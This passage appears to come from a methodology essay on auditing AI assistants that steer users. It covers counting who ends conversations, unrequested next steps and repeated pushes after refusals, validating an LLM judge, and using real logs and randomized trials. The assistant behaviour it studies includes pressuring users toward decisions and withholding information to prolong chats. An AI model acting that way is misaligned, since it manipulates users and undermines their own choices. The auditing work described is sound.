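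Testing a finished product is harder because its instructions are usually hidden. An auditor needs only an ordinary user account to show that the product steers people. If the company also shares the instructions, the auditor can run the model with and without them to see whether they cause the steering.

**2. Count the pushes.** At least three counts are necessary:

- Who starts the ending? This is whoever first suggests stopping, says goodbye or treats the matter as settled.
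- How often does the assistant take or propose a next step that the user didn't ask for? Drafting the acceptance letter should count separately from offering to draft it, because the woman can ignore an offer.
- How often does the assistant push again after a refusal? Giving a new and relevant reason should count separately from repeating the request.

The auditor should report the last count as a share of refusals rather than of conversations, or an assistant whose users seldom refuse will look better than it is. The auditor should also count attempts to prolong the conversation, including hints that withhold information, since a developer who stops an assistant from pushing toward closure may create the opposite habit. Some pushes are justified, such as telling someone to leave a room full of toxic gas, so the auditor should write down the exceptions before seeing any results.

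**3. Checking the judge.** Two people should label a sample of the transcripts without knowing which version they are reading or what the judge decided. They should check each count separately, because a judge may easily recognise a goodbye but miss a repeated request. In the career study, one model was good enough for ten of the twelve features coded, but the other two required a more capable model.

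That study scored its candidate judges only on messages where both human coders had agreed. This gives a clear answer key but leaves out the hardest cases, so it probably makes the judges look better than they are. An auditor should report those cases too.

When pushes are rare, it is hard to find out what the judge misses. In the example of 10,000 conversations, only about one in 470 unflagged conversations contains a push, so people could read hundreds and find none. The auditor can add conversations with known pushes and count how many the judge catches, although invented pushes may be easier to spot than real ones.

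Pairing makes the judge's mistakes less harmful. If the judge in the example makes the same kinds of errors in both versions, a true difference of 2 percentage points shrinks only to 1.7. The comparison becomes misleading if the judge treats the versions differently, for instance because it can see the instruction about the fee. The auditor should therefore hide that instruction from the judge.

**The fourth step is to examine real logs.** An auditor can use invented conversations to find conditions under which an assistant pushes people, but not to learn how often those conditions occur. The company can measure that from its records and compare the weeks before and after it releases a new model. Outsiders can ask users to donate their conversations, as Karnam and colleagues did, though people who donate may not be typical. Either way, the auditor should remove personal details and recheck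 the judge, because real users write less tidily than simulated ones.

An auditor can also follow up with users, because a log seldom shows why someone stopped. A user may have closed the window because she had her answer or because she was fed up. The auditor could ask her the next day whether the conversation ended when she wanted it to and whether she feels that any decision she made was her own. Her answers would not be enough by themselves, since people can be pleased with a conversation that misled them.

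A company could therefore give a random half of its users a version of the assistant that asks for a decision only once and accepts "not yet". Nobody would face more pressure than before, and the company could see whether the change affected what people decided and how they felt about it later. The study would have to be large. In the career trial, nothing the chatbot did predicted how people felt about their plans a month later, but the researchers had data from only 89 people by then.
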